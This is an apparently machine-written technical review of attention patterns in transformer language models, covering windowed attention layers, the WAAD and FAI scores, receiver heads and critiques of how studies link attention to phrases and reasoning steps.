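Li and Cotterell trained small models on strings of up to 40 tokens and tested them on up to 500. Without position encoding, the results matched the theory on all eight languages they tried. RoPE helped local heads with wider windows, but it didn't make up for their absence in global-only models. This is consistent with the finding that large models have previous-token heads. The number task suggests that a model may learn such a head at one length and still fail on texts twelve times as long.

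Li and Cotterell then trained models the size of GPT-2 small on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Models in which half the heads saw only the previous token had the lowest perplexity under all three position encodings tested, 11.5 to 69.7 points below global-only models. Wider windows generally did worse. They call the experiment a sanity check, and with so little training text, models may benefit more than usual from not having to learn which positions to attend to.

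*LoGo*, a larger comparison, found almost no such gain. It trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The training loss (lower is better) was 2.119 with full attention everywhere, 2.121 with half the layers restricted to 128 tokens, and 2.122 with half the heads restricted. These windows were far wider than one token, so the result doesn't test Li and Cotterell's preferred design, but it suggests that local attention in general brings no large improvement at this scale.

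### Layers with a built-in window

Designers usually restrict whole layers rather than single heads. In a windowed layer, a mask hides all but the most recent tokens, which saves memory. Google's Gemma 3 (2025) has five windowed layers for every layer that can attend to all earlier tokens. *ZGCM-1* (2026) reports the same ratio in an open model for mathematics and search. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) also gives this ratio for every model except the smallest, which has four to one. The text of Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) gives a ratio of three to one, but its summary table gives two to one. The model's 52 layers divide evenly into blocks of four but not blocks of three, which supports the three-to-one ratio.

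The windows vary more than the ratios. The sizes for the two Gemma models come from *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) and *AnchorCredit* (2026), which both analysed attention in them:

| Model | Windowed layers per global layer | Window in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 | 1,024 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 5 | 512 |
| ZGCM-1 | 5 | 128 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 3 | 2,048 |

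*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) also uses a 128-token window, but gives the first layer full reach to stabilise early learning.

Some designers adjust RoPE to suit each kind of layer. Gemma 4's global layers use slower rotations than its windowed layers and rotate only a quarter of their dimension pairs, so the rest can match content at any distance. Muse Glimmer's global layers use no rotation. Their heads are purely symbolic by the shuffling definition, but their input vectors already carry some position information from the windowed layers below.

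In a windowed layer, the mask limits a head's span, so a head with a 128-token window can't have a span above 127, whatever it would have learned without the mask. ZGCM-1 has windows in 27 of its 32 layers. If every layer has the same number of heads, only 16% of heads can attend further than the window allows, so at least 48% of the heads in a "global" group made up of the top 30% by span would be windowed. Sampling a few layers can also miss the global ones. ZGCM-1's global layers are 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30, so a sample of layers 11, 13, 15, 17 and 19 would include none of them. It makes more sense to sort heads within the global layers only, though the choice of global layers also matters. In a test with Gemma 4 E4B that used attention to rank associations for 7,807 sentences of reasoning, *AnchorCredit* reported 93.4% agreement when it averaged all seven global layers, but 81.5% with only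 the first two.

The attention window limits a head's reach only when the text is longer than the window. In a shorter text, a head's short span reflects what it has learned.

An experiment with Gemma 4 shows that attention shifts when the window's contents change. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) gave the model some text, an image and then a question. When the image took up about 1,080 tokens, the opening text was outside the window, and the image received 51% to 60% of the question's attention in the windowed layers. When the image was cut to 261 tokens, the opening text came within the window and received 37% to 49%, while the image's share fell to between 14% and 19%. The image's smaller size may explain part of that fall, but the newly visible text must also have drawn attention away, because the most attended image token lost two-thirds or more of its weight despite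 having fewer image tokens to compete with.

Windows also change the attention sink, because in a long text the first token falls outside the window. OpenAI's gpt-oss models address this by adding a learned number to the softmax denominator, so a row's weights can sum to less than 1 and a head can stay idle without a sink token. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) adopted the method and found that models with mostly windowed layers then matched or beat models with full attention in every layer. The corrected span from the previous section divides by the total weight, which keeps idle heads in such a model from appearing more local than they are.

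Text outside a layer's window can still influence a token. As *Post-Boundary Bridge* (2026) explains, windowed layers can relay information, each passing it on by up to one window. Five layers with 128-token windows can carry it 635 tokens. In practice the relay may work poorly. *INTRA* (2026) adapted Llama-3.1-8B to use 4,096-token windows in all 32 layers, enough in principle to cover 130,000 tokens. On a test of finding hidden facts, the model scored a perfect 1.000 in texts of about 4,000 tokens but only 0.111 at 32,000. In a separate test, 28 layers had much narrower windows. The model scored 1.000 when the other four layers had full reach and 0.028 when they had windows too.

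### Letting each token choose

LoGo varies attention reach by token instead of giving every token in a layer the same fixed window. Each layer has a local branch with a 128-token window and a global branch with full reach. A small gate computes a number between 0 and 1 from each token's vector, and the global branch runs only for tokens whose number is above a threshold. Training adjusts this threshold so that about half the tokens use the global branch. The gate's result for a token applies to every head in the layer.

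LoGo's training loss was 2.112, slightly better than the three fixed designs. Part of this gain may come from a step that rescales each branch's output. In a simplified version of LoGo, removing the step raised the loss from 2.114 to 2.121, the same as for the model with half its layers windowed. The difference was larger in finding hidden facts in texts of about 64,000 tokens, after further training on long texts:

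| Design | Score |
|---|---|
| Full reach everywhere | 42.8 |
| Half the layers windowed | 44.9 |
| Half the heads windowed | 34.0 |
| Each token chooses | 52.5 |

The tokens that used the global branch most included words repeated from far back in the text, where a distant match helps predict what comes next. Tokens just after a switch from one language to another used it less.

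## Reading the sawtooth near the diagonal

The sawtooth shows how the reach of the local heads changes from token to token. Li and colleagues track these changes by computing a score called the Windowed Average Attention Distance (WAAD) for every token in the answer.

### Computing WAAD

WAAD is the average distance that the local heads look back from a token, with any distance above a small window $W$ counted as $W$:

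$$\mathrm{WAAD}_t = \sum_{s \le t} \bar A^{\mathrm{loc}}_{t,s}\,\min(t-s,\,W)$$

Here $\bar A^{\mathrm{loc}}$ is the averaged map of the local group, $t$ is the token that attends and $s$ is a token it attends to. Li and colleagues set $W$ to 10 in their analysis, so the score ranges from 0, when $t$ attends only to itself, to 10, when it attends only to tokens ten or more positions back.

For a token in the middle of a set phrase, the local heads might give 0.80 of its attention to the previous token, 0.15 to the one before that and 0.05 to the first token of the text, hundreds of positions away. With distances capped at 10, its WAAD is 0.80 × 1 + 0.15 × 2 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.6. The token that opens the next phrase might give half its attention to the previous token and half to a token 40 positions back, so its WAAD is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 5.5.

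Without the cap, distant tokens would dominate the score. At position 500, the 0.05 on the first token would add about 25 instead of 0.5, and even more at later positions. But the cap also makes distances of 10 and 400 count the same, so a high WAAD shows that attention goes to tokens outside the neighbourhood but not which ones.

The attention that produces a peak may have gone to the attention sink. An opener that gives half its attention to the previous token and half to the sink also scores 5.5, although the heads read almost nothing from the sink. A peak alone therefore doesn't show that the model used earlier context. If the sink's share were the same at every token, it would raise all the scores together and do little harm. In practice, heads tend to attend to the sink wherever the text contains nothing relevant to their function, as BERT's direct-object head did on words that weren't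 nouns. If the local heads do this at the start of a phrase, WAAD will peak there even though they have read almost nothing from earlier context.

*On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction* (2026) reports an extreme case in a small transformer. The average attention distance was about what perfectly even attention would give, although almost all the attention went to a few fixed positions, usually among the first tokens.

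The repair is the same as for the span: leave out the sink and divide by the weight that remains.

| Token | Where the weight goes | WAAD | WAAD without the sink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of a phrase | 0.80 one back, 0.15 two back, 0.05 sink | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Opener that reads a distant token | 0.50 one back, 0.50 forty back | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Opener that is half idle | 0.50 one back, 0.50 sink | 5.5 | 1.0 |

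The span covers a whole answer, so it can pool all the rows before dividing, whereas each WAAD value uses only one row. If 99% of that row's attention is on the sink, the corrected score depends on the remaining 1%. Skipping such rows, as Vig and Belinkov did when they measured the entropy of attention, and plotting the sink's share below the WAAD curve is safer.

### Two shapes of tooth

Two quite different habits can make the distance rise and fall once per phrase. Suppose two heads read a pair of four-token phrases. One attends from every token to the first token of the current phrase. The other attends to the previous token, except at the start of a phrase, where it looks far back. Their WAAD scores would be:

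| Position in the phrase | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that attends to the phrase's start | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Head that looks far back from the opener | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the upper row, the distance climbs through the phrase and then resets, while in the lower row it peaks at the opener and drops immediately. If the heads follow the climbing pattern, treating every peak as an opener would pick out the last token of each phrase instead. The two patterns also look different in an attention map. When the tokens in a phrase all attend to its start, they share a column and form a short vertical streak down from the diagonal. When an opener attends far back, a single row extends to the left, and the rows below it are close to the diagonal again.

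Li and colleagues report the peak-and-drop shape, but the climbing shape was reported earlier. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (2019), a study of translation-model encoders, describes runs of neighbouring tokens that all attend to the same position and compares them with the phrases in treebanks, which are collections of sentences with their grammar marked up. Those encoders can attend in both directions, so the shared position need not be the first in the run. Most heads put nearly all of each token's attention on a single position, and a given head usually behaved the same way in every sentence.

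A local group could easily contain heads of both kinds. If half of them followed each pattern in the table, the average over a phrase would be 5, 1, 1.5 and 2. The peak at the opener would still be visible, but the climb from 1 to 2 would be easy to miss. Plotting a few dozen heads separately would show how many follow each pattern.

The timing of the peak also conflicts with Li and colleagues' description of it as the model retrieving earlier context to generate the opening token. Each row feeds the prediction of the next token, so attention to distant tokens in the row for "by" comes too late to help choose "by". The attention that could have helped is one row higher, at the last token of the previous phrase. A peak at an opening token may still reflect planning for the rest of the phrase.

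Hu and colleagues had this problem when they tried using WAAD to decide when to correct a model's next token. The next token had no attention row yet, so they used the previous token's score. Anyone repeating the analysis can check WAAD at both the opener and the token before it to see where it peaks.

### What Li and colleagues measured

The phrase "by the way" is only an illustration and doesn't occur in the plotted answer, which is the shortest correct one and solves a problem about three people's jewels. Three of the answer's nine sentences repeat clauses of the problem word for word, such as "Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's jewels". Most of the others are short and formulaic. In a text like this, the start of a phrase is often also the start of a sentence, the first token after a full stop, and the point where copying begins or ends, so a peak there fits almost any explanation.

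Alternating peaks and valleys are weak evidence of structure by themselves. In a long series of random numbers, one in three is higher than both its neighbours, so the peaks are three positions apart on average, about the length of a short phrase. Peaks show structure only if they fall in particular places more often than they would by chance.

The quantitative evidence is the link to token entropy, the model's uncertainty about which token comes next. Over 70 problems, entropy averaged 0.3608 at WAAD peaks and 0.2386 over all tokens in the answers. The paper prints this difference as 51.97% in one table and 51.60% in another, while the two averages give 51.2%. The discrepancy is too small to matter. Li and colleagues repeated the measurement by layer, on a set of question-answering problems and with a different model:

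| Setting | Entropy at WAAD peaks | Entropy over all tokens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.3608 | 0.2386 | 51% |
| Bottom third of the layers | 0.3634 | 0.2386 | 52% |
| Middle third | 0.2996 | 0.2386 | 26% |
| Top third | 0.3300 | 0.2386 | 38% |
| Question answering | 0.7075 | 0.5250 | 35% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.3082 | 0.2404 | 28% |

The difference has the same sign in every row, so the link is probably real. The link is weakest in the middle third of the network, although maps from those layers gave the best results in training. The comparison slightly understates the link because the average over all tokens includes the peaks. If a quarter of the tokens were peaks, the rest would average about 0.20.

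The uncertainty is small, though. With natural logarithms, a choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.36 when the odds are about 88 to 12, and 0.24 when they are about 94 to 6. Averages like these usually come from a few very uncertain tokens among many nearly certain ones, so many peaks may fall on tokens where the entropy was close to zero. A histogram of the entropies at the peaks would show how many do.

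### Uncertainty at the start of a unit

Linguists knew long before transformers that the next symbol is hardest to guess where a new unit begins. Zellig Harris, in *From Phoneme to Morpheme* (1955), went through utterances one sound at a time and counted how many different sounds could come next. The count tended to fall within a word, or a meaningful part of one, and rise at its end. Jeffrey Elman, in *Finding Structure in Time* (1990), trained a small neural network to predict the next letter in text without spaces. Its error was high at the first letter of a word and fell as the word went on.

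Entropy should therefore be higher at WAAD peaks if they mark the starts of phrases, but it should also be higher if they mark the starts of words, sentences or lines of working. The link to entropy suggests that the teeth are related to the boundaries of some unit, or simply to tokens that are hard to predict.

Li and colleagues' explanation is that "local ambiguity triggers long-range consultation". By their formulas, though, the entropy at a token measures the model's uncertainty before it picks that token, while WAAD measures how far back the heads attend from the token once it is picked. That order allows a more mundane explanation for why the local heads attend further back after an uncertain choice. An unexpected token may have little connection with the few tokens before it, so the local heads put less weight on those and more on distant text or the sink. Removing the sink from WAAD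 would at least separate the heads that attend to distant text from those that put their weight on the sink.

Entropy also takes less compute than WAAD because it needs no attention map, and some training methods already concentrate on high-entropy tokens. WAAD is worth computing only if it captures something that entropy misses. It didn't seem to in Hu and colleagues' comparison, where entropy was the most reliable signal and the gains from attention depended more on how many tokens they corrected. However, they were trying to make answers safer and more helpful, so the result may not carry over to mathematics.

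### What a linguist would call a chunk

Steven Abney's *Parsing by Chunks* (1991) describes a typical chunk, such as "was sitting" or "on the bench", as a single content word surrounded by the function words that go with it. "By the way" fits this description. The sentence about Aaron's jewels would break into about five chunks, most of them one to three words long.

Li and colleagues use "chunk" more loosely, writing of phrasal chunks, semantic chunks and, in an appendix, the beginnings of reasoning chunks. A step of a solution can be many times as long as a prepositional phrase, yet a peak at the start of a sentence may mark the start of both. A looser definition makes it easier to find a chunk that starts at any given peak.

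A chunk can be defined exactly even if chunks vary in size. *The influence of Chunking on Dependency Crossing and Distance* (Lu, Xu and Liu, 2015) uses dependency grammar, which links every word to the word that governs it. The paper defines a chunk as a governing word together with its dependents, their dependents, and so on. Small chunks combine into larger ones until they make up the sentence. Lu and colleagues generated random structures for sentences of 23 words, the average length in a Chinese newspaper treebank. Dividing each sentence into chunks of roughly four to seven words gave the shortest links on average. Most links then stay inside a chunk and are short, and a single link, which may be long, joins one chunk to another.

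This gives some support to the idea that heads need to look further back at chunk boundaries. But the long link starts from the governing word, which often isn't the first word of the chunk. In "She bought the old wooden chair", "chair" governs "the", "old" and "wooden", and depends on "bought", four words earlier. A head that followed the grammar would look furthest back from the last word of this phrase. That would produce a tooth that climbs to a peak at the end of the phrase, whereas Li and colleagues' account puts the peak at the start.

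### Whether local heads follow grammar

Li and colleagues did not compare their peaks with a parser, a chunker or human annotations, so the paper has no direct evidence that the teeth are phrasal. Other researchers have compared attention with grammar, mostly using dependency links. Vig and Belinkov found that adjacent tokens had a grammatical link 42% of the time, compared with 7% for tokens five apart and 2% for tokens ten apart. A head that always attends to the previous token would therefore match the grammar fairly well without using grammatical information. Across the heads of GPT-2 small, those with a shorter average attention distance tended to match the grammar more closely, with a correlation of −0.73 between distance and match.

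Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, tried to control for this. For each head, they found the token that each token attended to most, and counted how often the pair matched a given relation in a treebank of English web text. They scored each relation by the success rate of its best head. They also scored paths of more than one link. In "He sat on the chair", "sat" links to "chair" and "chair" links to "on", so "sat" and "on" are two links apart. In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, the best head matched pairs like "sat" and "on" 63% to 71% of the time, but pairs like "sat" and "chair" only 27% to 41%.

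They then repeated the count without adjacent words. These are the scores for Llama 3 8B:

| Two-link path | Two links | One link | Two links, not adjacent | One link, not adjacent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "sat" to "on" in "sat on the chair" | 0.695 | 0.311 | 0.488 | 0.314 |
| "bread" to "and" in "bread and butter" | 0.519 | 0.479 | 0.361 | 0.478 |
| "head" to "of" in "head of the firm" | 0.829 | 0.451 | 0.415 | 0.451 |

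The two-link path kept its advantage for "sat on" in all three models, but the advantage reversed for "bread and" in all three and for "head of" in two. Only 1,022 of the 6,883 pairs like "head of" in the treebank were not adjacent, so most of the high score had come from attending to the previous word. Sashida and colleagues conclude that the main patterns persist, which is generous given these results. Their check also doesn't exclude heads that always attend two or three tokens back.

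Even the relation that survived does not easily fit the peak-and-drop tooth. A head that links "on" to "sat" attends one token back from the word that opens the phrase, while a head that links "chair" to "sat" attends three tokens back from the word that ends it.

The study also tested whether the models depend on such heads, by flattening their attention. For the 10% of heads that best matched a relation, Sashida and colleagues kept the weight on the first token and spread the rest evenly over the other tokens so far. If a head had 0.4 on the first token and 0.6 on the previous one, and six tokens were available besides the first, each of the six would get 0.1. They then ran two tests. BLiMP measures how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence of a nearly identical pair, and LAMBADA asks for the last word of a passage when the final sentence alone isn't enough to guess it. GPT-2 XL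 lost this many percentage points:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for pairs like "sat" and "chair" | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for pairs like "sat" and "on" | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both sets together | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than those from flattening the same number of randomly chosen heads. The results were similar for most other relations and models, though in Llama 3 8B the difference between selected and random heads was smaller on LAMBADA.

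The heads evidently matter, but the experiment doesn't show that grammar is the reason. A random set will include many idle heads, and flattening an idle head while keeping its weight on the first token changes almost nothing. The chosen heads can't be idle most of the time, or they wouldn't have matched so many word pairs. A fairer control would flatten heads that are just as active and local but match the grammar poorly. The large losses on LAMBADA, which isn't a test of grammar, also suggest that these heads do more than track syntax.

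### Other explanations for the teeth

The teeth might mark words. Tokenizers split rarer words into pieces, and a name such as "Siobhan" probably takes several. The later pieces depend heavily on the earlier ones, so attention would stay close until the word ends. Sashida and colleagues avoided this effect by merging each word's pieces, summing the attention to them and averaging the attention from them. Doing the same before computing WAAD would remove any teeth that lie inside words.

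Punctuation might also explain the teeth. Li and colleagues noticed that commas, full stops and line breaks attract extra attention in many layers and heads, and suggested that the model gathers information there. Since punctuation often separates phrases, teeth that follow punctuation would look as if they followed phrases. *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020) offers a way to separate the two explanations. It describes each head by 21 numbers: the attention to commas, to full stops, to each of BERT's two special tokens, to the token itself, and to tokens in each of 16 distance bands. Attention to a comma doesn't count towards any distance band. Splitting each token's attention the same way would show how much of a WAAD peak is attention to punctuation. A researcher could also insert a comma at a clause boundary and see whether the peak changes.

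The sawtooth may also come from memorized token sequences rather than phrases. In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) studied small two-layer, attention-only models. Some heads attended to the previous or current token, and others continued a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. Removing any of the remaining heads mainly hurt the prediction of multigrams, which are common sequences of tokens, typically three or four long. Testing a head on "by the way" can't separate the two explanations, because it is both a common sequence and a phrase. Testing it on "one of the" could, because that sequence is just as familiar but stops in the middle of a phrase.

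These explanations, along with uncertainty, predict peaks in different places:

| What the teeth mark | Where WAAD should peak | A case that would tell |
|---|---|---|
| Words | At the first piece of every word | The teeth vanish after merging the pieces |
| Punctuation | Just after commas, full stops and line breaks | Phrases with no punctuation before them show no peak |
| Memorised sequences | At the start of a familiar sequence | "One of the" behaves like "by the way" |
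| Uncertainty | At any token that was hard to predict | A surprising adjective inside a phrase shows a peak |
| Phrases | At every phrase opener | Even a fully predictable opener shows a peak |

In the jewels answer, once the model has started to copy "Aaron has 5 more jewels than half of Raymond's jewels", it can probably predict each word with near certainty, but "than" and "of" still open phrases. If WAAD peaks at those two words, predictability can't be the whole explanation. If it stays flat until the copying ends, that would be evidence against the phrasal reading. One example wouldn't be enough, but solutions to word problems contain many copied clauses.

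A full test would take several hundred answers, chosen at random and not for their length, merge the word pieces, exclude the sink and mark the phrase openers with a chunker. It would then compare words that open a phrase with words inside one, matching them for entropy and leaving out any that follow punctuation. If phrases are three words long, a peak placed at random has a one in three chance of hitting an opener, and allowing an error of one word in either direction would make a hit certain. To guard against chance matches, the test would also shift all the marked boundaries by one word and score the peaks again. If the peaks fit the shifted boundaries about as well as the real ones, they don't mark phrases.

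## Finding the tokens that later text keeps attending to

Li and colleagues use a score called Future Attention Influence (FAI) to measure the vertical stripes in the averaged attention map of the global heads. It shows how much attention a token receives from later tokens, whereas WAAD describes how far back the token attends.

### Computing FAI

FAI is the average weight that a token receives from a chosen set of later tokens:

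$$\mathrm{FAI}_s = \frac{1}{|T_s|}\sum_{t \in T_s} \bar A^{\mathrm{glob}}_{t,s}$$

Here $\bar A^{\mathrm{glob}}$ is the averaged attention map of the global group, $s$ is the token being scored, and $T_s$ is the set of later positions included in the score.

In the jewels answer, the model calculates that Aaron has 20 + 5 = 25 jewels, and about 30 tokens later it subtracts 2 from that number. In a hypothetical case, "25" is a single token followed by 40 others. Two of them, around the subtraction, attend to it with weight 0.20 each, and the other 38 with weight 0.005 each, so its FAI is (2 × 0.20 + 38 × 0.005) / 40 = 0.0148. A comma that receives a weight of 0.015 from each of 40 later tokens has a slightly higher FAI of 0.0150.

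The two scores are nearly equal, even though the number gets a lot of attention at one step and the comma gets a little at every step. Plotting the whole attention column for each of the highest-scoring tokens would show whether its attention is concentrated or spread out.

Some heads also contribute more than others, because idle heads add little to any stripe except the sink's. Oskin found that a third of the heads in Mistral-7B account for half of the attention that doesn't go to sinks.

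### Which later tokens to count

In their analysis, Li and colleagues define $T_s$ as the tokens from $s$ itself to the end of the answer. In their training runs, they include only the tokens from 10 to 100 positions after $s$. The lower limit leaves out tokens that attend to $s$ mainly because it is close by.

The first definition favours late tokens because the few tokens that follow them are all nearby. For example, in a 120-token answer where no token is special, each token might get 0.02 of the attention from each of the next nine tokens and 0.002 from each token after that.

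| Position of the token | Tokens after it | FAI to the end of the answer | FAI from 10 to 100 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 0.0035 | 0.0020 |
| 60 | 60 | 0.0047 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 20 | 0.0101 | 0.0020 |
| 110 | 10 | 0.0182 | 0.0020 |
| 115 | 5 | 0.0200 | none |

The first kind of score rises more than fivefold because of position alone. The second kind stays level, but the last ten tokens have no score because no token comes ten or more positions after them. In the jewels answer, those ten tokens include the final "23".

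Li and colleagues report that high-FAI tokens become denser near the final answer, but an average that runs to the end of the answer could produce that result by itself. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) describes the same bias in attention between sentences, along with an opposite bias that favours earlier positions. The second bias arises because the weights in a row add up to 1, so a later row has to divide them among more tokens. If every row spread its weight evenly over a prompt of 100 tokens and the answer so far, the token at position 10 would score 0.0063 and the one at position 110 would score 0.0046. This dilution is mild in a short answer but would be much stronger in a text of several thousand tokens. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

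The higher density could still be partly real. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (2026) found that in correct solutions, the answer tokens' attention drifts forward along the reasoning as the model writes the answer. Later tokens may therefore attend to later steps because those steps are relevant. Dividing each attention weight by the average weight at the same distance would remove most of the effect of nearness and show whether any extra density remains.

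The training results suggest that including the nearest tokens in the count does more than add noise. Models trained with FAI averaged 38.2 on five mathematics benchmarks when the count started 10 tokens ahead, 37.6 when it started 5 ahead and 34.8 when it started at the token itself, compared with 37.1 without any attention signal. Running the count to the end of the answer, instead of stopping 100 tokens ahead, lowered the average from 38.2 to 37.4. The published statistics use a count that starts at the token and runs to the end, so they combine the two settings that did worst in these comparisons.

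A third option is to score all earlier text by the attention it receives from the same later tokens. *ATTNPO* (2026) scores whole reasoning steps, using only the attention from the final answer. It looks for heads that attend to essential steps and ignore redundant ones, which it calls key-focus heads. Early and late steps are then scored over the same number of attention rows, though late steps are still nearer to the answer. A number that the model needed only halfway through its reasoning would score low. The method also needs reliable labels for which steps are essential. These are hard to get on difficult problems, where a step that looks redundant may still help the model find the solution.

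### Numbers and punctuation

To see which tokens score high, Li and colleagues coloured the tokens of randomly chosen answers by their FAI. Intermediate results, like the "25" above, typically attract a lot of attention, which makes sense because later steps need those numbers. But punctuation marks and line breaks, which might also explain the sawtooth, typically attract a lot of attention too.

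Li and colleagues suggest that the model gathers information at punctuation marks and passes it on to later tokens. In their account, heads learn to connect these marks because they occur regularly and fall at natural boundaries. This could work, since a later token could get the gist of a sentence from the vector at its full stop.

Oskin's work on Mistral-7B suggests a less interesting explanation. He found that the first few dozen tokens of a document, and function words far back in it, receive attention although they carry no information relevant to the query. They matter because they add to the softmax denominator. If their values are close to zero, they scale down the head's output as an attention sink does, and removing them would make the output larger than it was during training. Oskin calls these tokens anchors, which is almost the opposite of what Li and colleagues mean by the word.

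A comma or full stop may summarize the text before it, or it may be an attention sink that absorbs attention the head doesn't need elsewhere. It could also do one in some heads and the other in others. A full stop that summarizes its sentence should have a value vector of ordinary length that differs from one sentence to the next, while the value vector of one that acts as a sink could be close to zero. Computing every statistic with and without punctuation would also help, because a result about "anchor tokens" may otherwise be mostly about full stops.

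### Receiver heads

Bogdan and colleagues reached a similar idea by looking for heads that concentrate their attention on a few places, rather than heads that attend far back. They worked with sentences instead of tokens. Their main model was R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a DeepSeek model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. They chose ten hard problems from MATH, a set of competition questions, and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The 20 responses averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens.

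For each head, they first averaged the weights over all pairs of tokens in two sentences, which turns the token map into a much smaller sentence map. A sentence's score is the average of its column in that map, counting only pairs at least four sentences apart. They then measured how unevenly each head's scores are spread, using the kurtosis:

$$K = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_k-\bar x}{\sigma}\right)^4$$

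Here $x_k$ is the score of sentence $k$, $n$ is the number of sentences, and $\bar x$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores. The fourth power makes a few extreme values dominate the result. If a head gives one sentence in 100 a high score and the other 99 the same low score, $K$ is 98. If it gives half of the sentences the high score, $K$ is 1. The receiver heads are those with the highest kurtosis, averaged over the responses.

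Kurtosis depends on the shape of the distribution, not the amount of attention. In the first example, $K$ is 98 whether the favoured sentence gets twice the weight of the others or 200 times as much. So a head that puts nearly all its weight on the sink can still count as a receiver head because of how it distributes the rest.

The classification is fairly stable. Bogdan and colleagues computed each head's kurtosis separately for two halves of the problems, and the two sets of values correlated at .67. Receiver heads also tend to favour the same sentences. Among the 16 heads with the highest kurtosis, out of 1,920, the average correlation between two heads' sentence scores was .60. The average for randomly chosen heads was .45, so much of the agreement seems to come from something that affects heads in general, such as position in the text or punctuation.

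### Which sentences they favour

Bogdan and colleagues had GPT-4o sort the sentences into eight types. Receiver heads attended most to sentences that state a plan, express doubt or check earlier work. They attended very little to active computation sentences, which made up about a third of the total.

One of the problems is to find how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has when written in binary. The model first answers 20, because each of the five digits corresponds to four bits. It then converts the number to decimal, gets 19, and rechecks its arithmetic before explaining the difference. The sentences that receive the most attention tend to start a computation or state a key conclusion. They divide the response into blocks: setting up the conversion (sentences 13 to 19), carrying it out (20 to 33), finding the number of bits (34 to 41), and so on. Bogdan and colleagues call these blocks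 chunks too, but each covers several sentences, so they are far longer than the phrases the sawtooth is supposed to mark.

*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) applied the same method to R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a smaller model from the same family. Many of the highest-scoring sentences were again about planning or reflection. MATS, the research programme behind *Thought Anchors*, lists a revised abstract for that paper, which still includes the claim that specialised heads attend to such sentences.

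This seems to conflict with the FAI findings. The tokens that Li and colleagues single out hold intermediate results, which mostly appear in computation sentences, and receiver heads attend little to those sentences. Part of the conflict may come from averaging attention over each sentence. If the result at the end of a 20-token calculation gets 0.02 from later text and every other token gets 0.001, the sentence averages about 0.002, a tenth of what the result gets. The models and texts also differ. Qwen3-4B-Base writes short, direct solutions to school problems, which contain few doubts or checks for later text to attend to.

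Sentence length may also favour some types of sentence over others. Suppose a full stop gets 0.01 attention from later text and every other token gets 0.001. A four-token sentence then averages 0.0033 and a 20-token sentence 0.0015, regardless of content. Remarks such as "Let me check that" are often short, while a line of arithmetic can take many tokens. Comparing sentences of the same length, or leaving out punctuation before averaging, would show how much of the preference for plans and doubts remains.

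### Reasoning models and base models

Bogdan and colleagues also tested whether training a model to reason makes its heads more selective. They fed the same responses to the base version of Qwen-14B, which had no such training, and identified its receiver heads in the same way. The sentences with the highest scores got 1.8 times as much attention in the reasoning model as in the base model. However, the reasoning model had written the responses, so the base model was processing a style it would not normally produce. A second reasoning model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed no difference from its base model, and Bogdan and colleagues call their conclusion "somewhat tenuous".

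Studies also disagree about where receiver heads sit in the network. In the Qwen model they were more common in later layers, but Bogdan and colleagues saw no such trend in R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A LessWrong post, *understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes*, found them concentrated in the later layers of the same Llama model. In that post, the model had to judge whether a defendant was guilty, so the location may depend on the text as well as the model.

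### Whether the two methods find the same tokens

Li and colleagues compared the two methods by computing FAI twice for each token, once from the global heads and once from receiver heads. On 70 school mathematics problems, 60.84% of the peaks in the receiver version were also peaks in the global version. Peaks placed at random would have matched 22.41% of the time. In question answering, the figures were 64.78% and 20.27%, and in Llama-3.1-8B they were 72.25% and 24.19%.

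The overlap is large, but random placement is a weak baseline. If even randomly chosen heads in R1-Distill-Qwen-14B have a correlation of .45, almost any two groups of heads should share more peaks than random placement would produce. The same head can also belong to both groups, since a head that attends far back may concentrate on a few tokens, and its stripes then appear in both versions. A better test would use two groups with no heads in common and compare their overlap with the overlap between the global group and a random group of the same size.

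The agreement shows that the choice between span and kurtosis makes less difference than one might fear, but both scores come from the same attention weights, so it can't show that the tokens matter to the model. Li and colleagues tested that causally by replacing tokens, and Bogdan and colleagues did so by resampling or hiding sentences.

### The proposed two-beat rhythm

Li and colleagues combine WAAD and FAI into a two-beat account of how a model reasons. In the first beat, the model reaches the end of a chunk, looks back over the earlier text and writes a preplan token, which opens the next chunk. A peak in WAAD marks this token. In the second beat, at the same token or the next one, the model writes an anchor token, which later text keeps attending to. A peak in FAI marks the anchor token. In a poster presented in 2026, Li and colleagues call the two beats "lookback summary" and "stabilized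 carryover".

The evidence is how often an FAI peak falls on a WAAD peak or immediately after it. To estimate the chance rate, they shuffled the positions of the FAI peaks:

| Setting | At or just after a WAAD peak | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B-Base | 52.53% | 36.87% |
| Bottom third of the layers | 54.95% | 40.25% |
| Middle third | 51.69% | 41.08% |
| Top third | 56.88% | 35.56% |
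| Question answering | 48.99% | 36.87% |
| Mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 40.22% | 30.00% |

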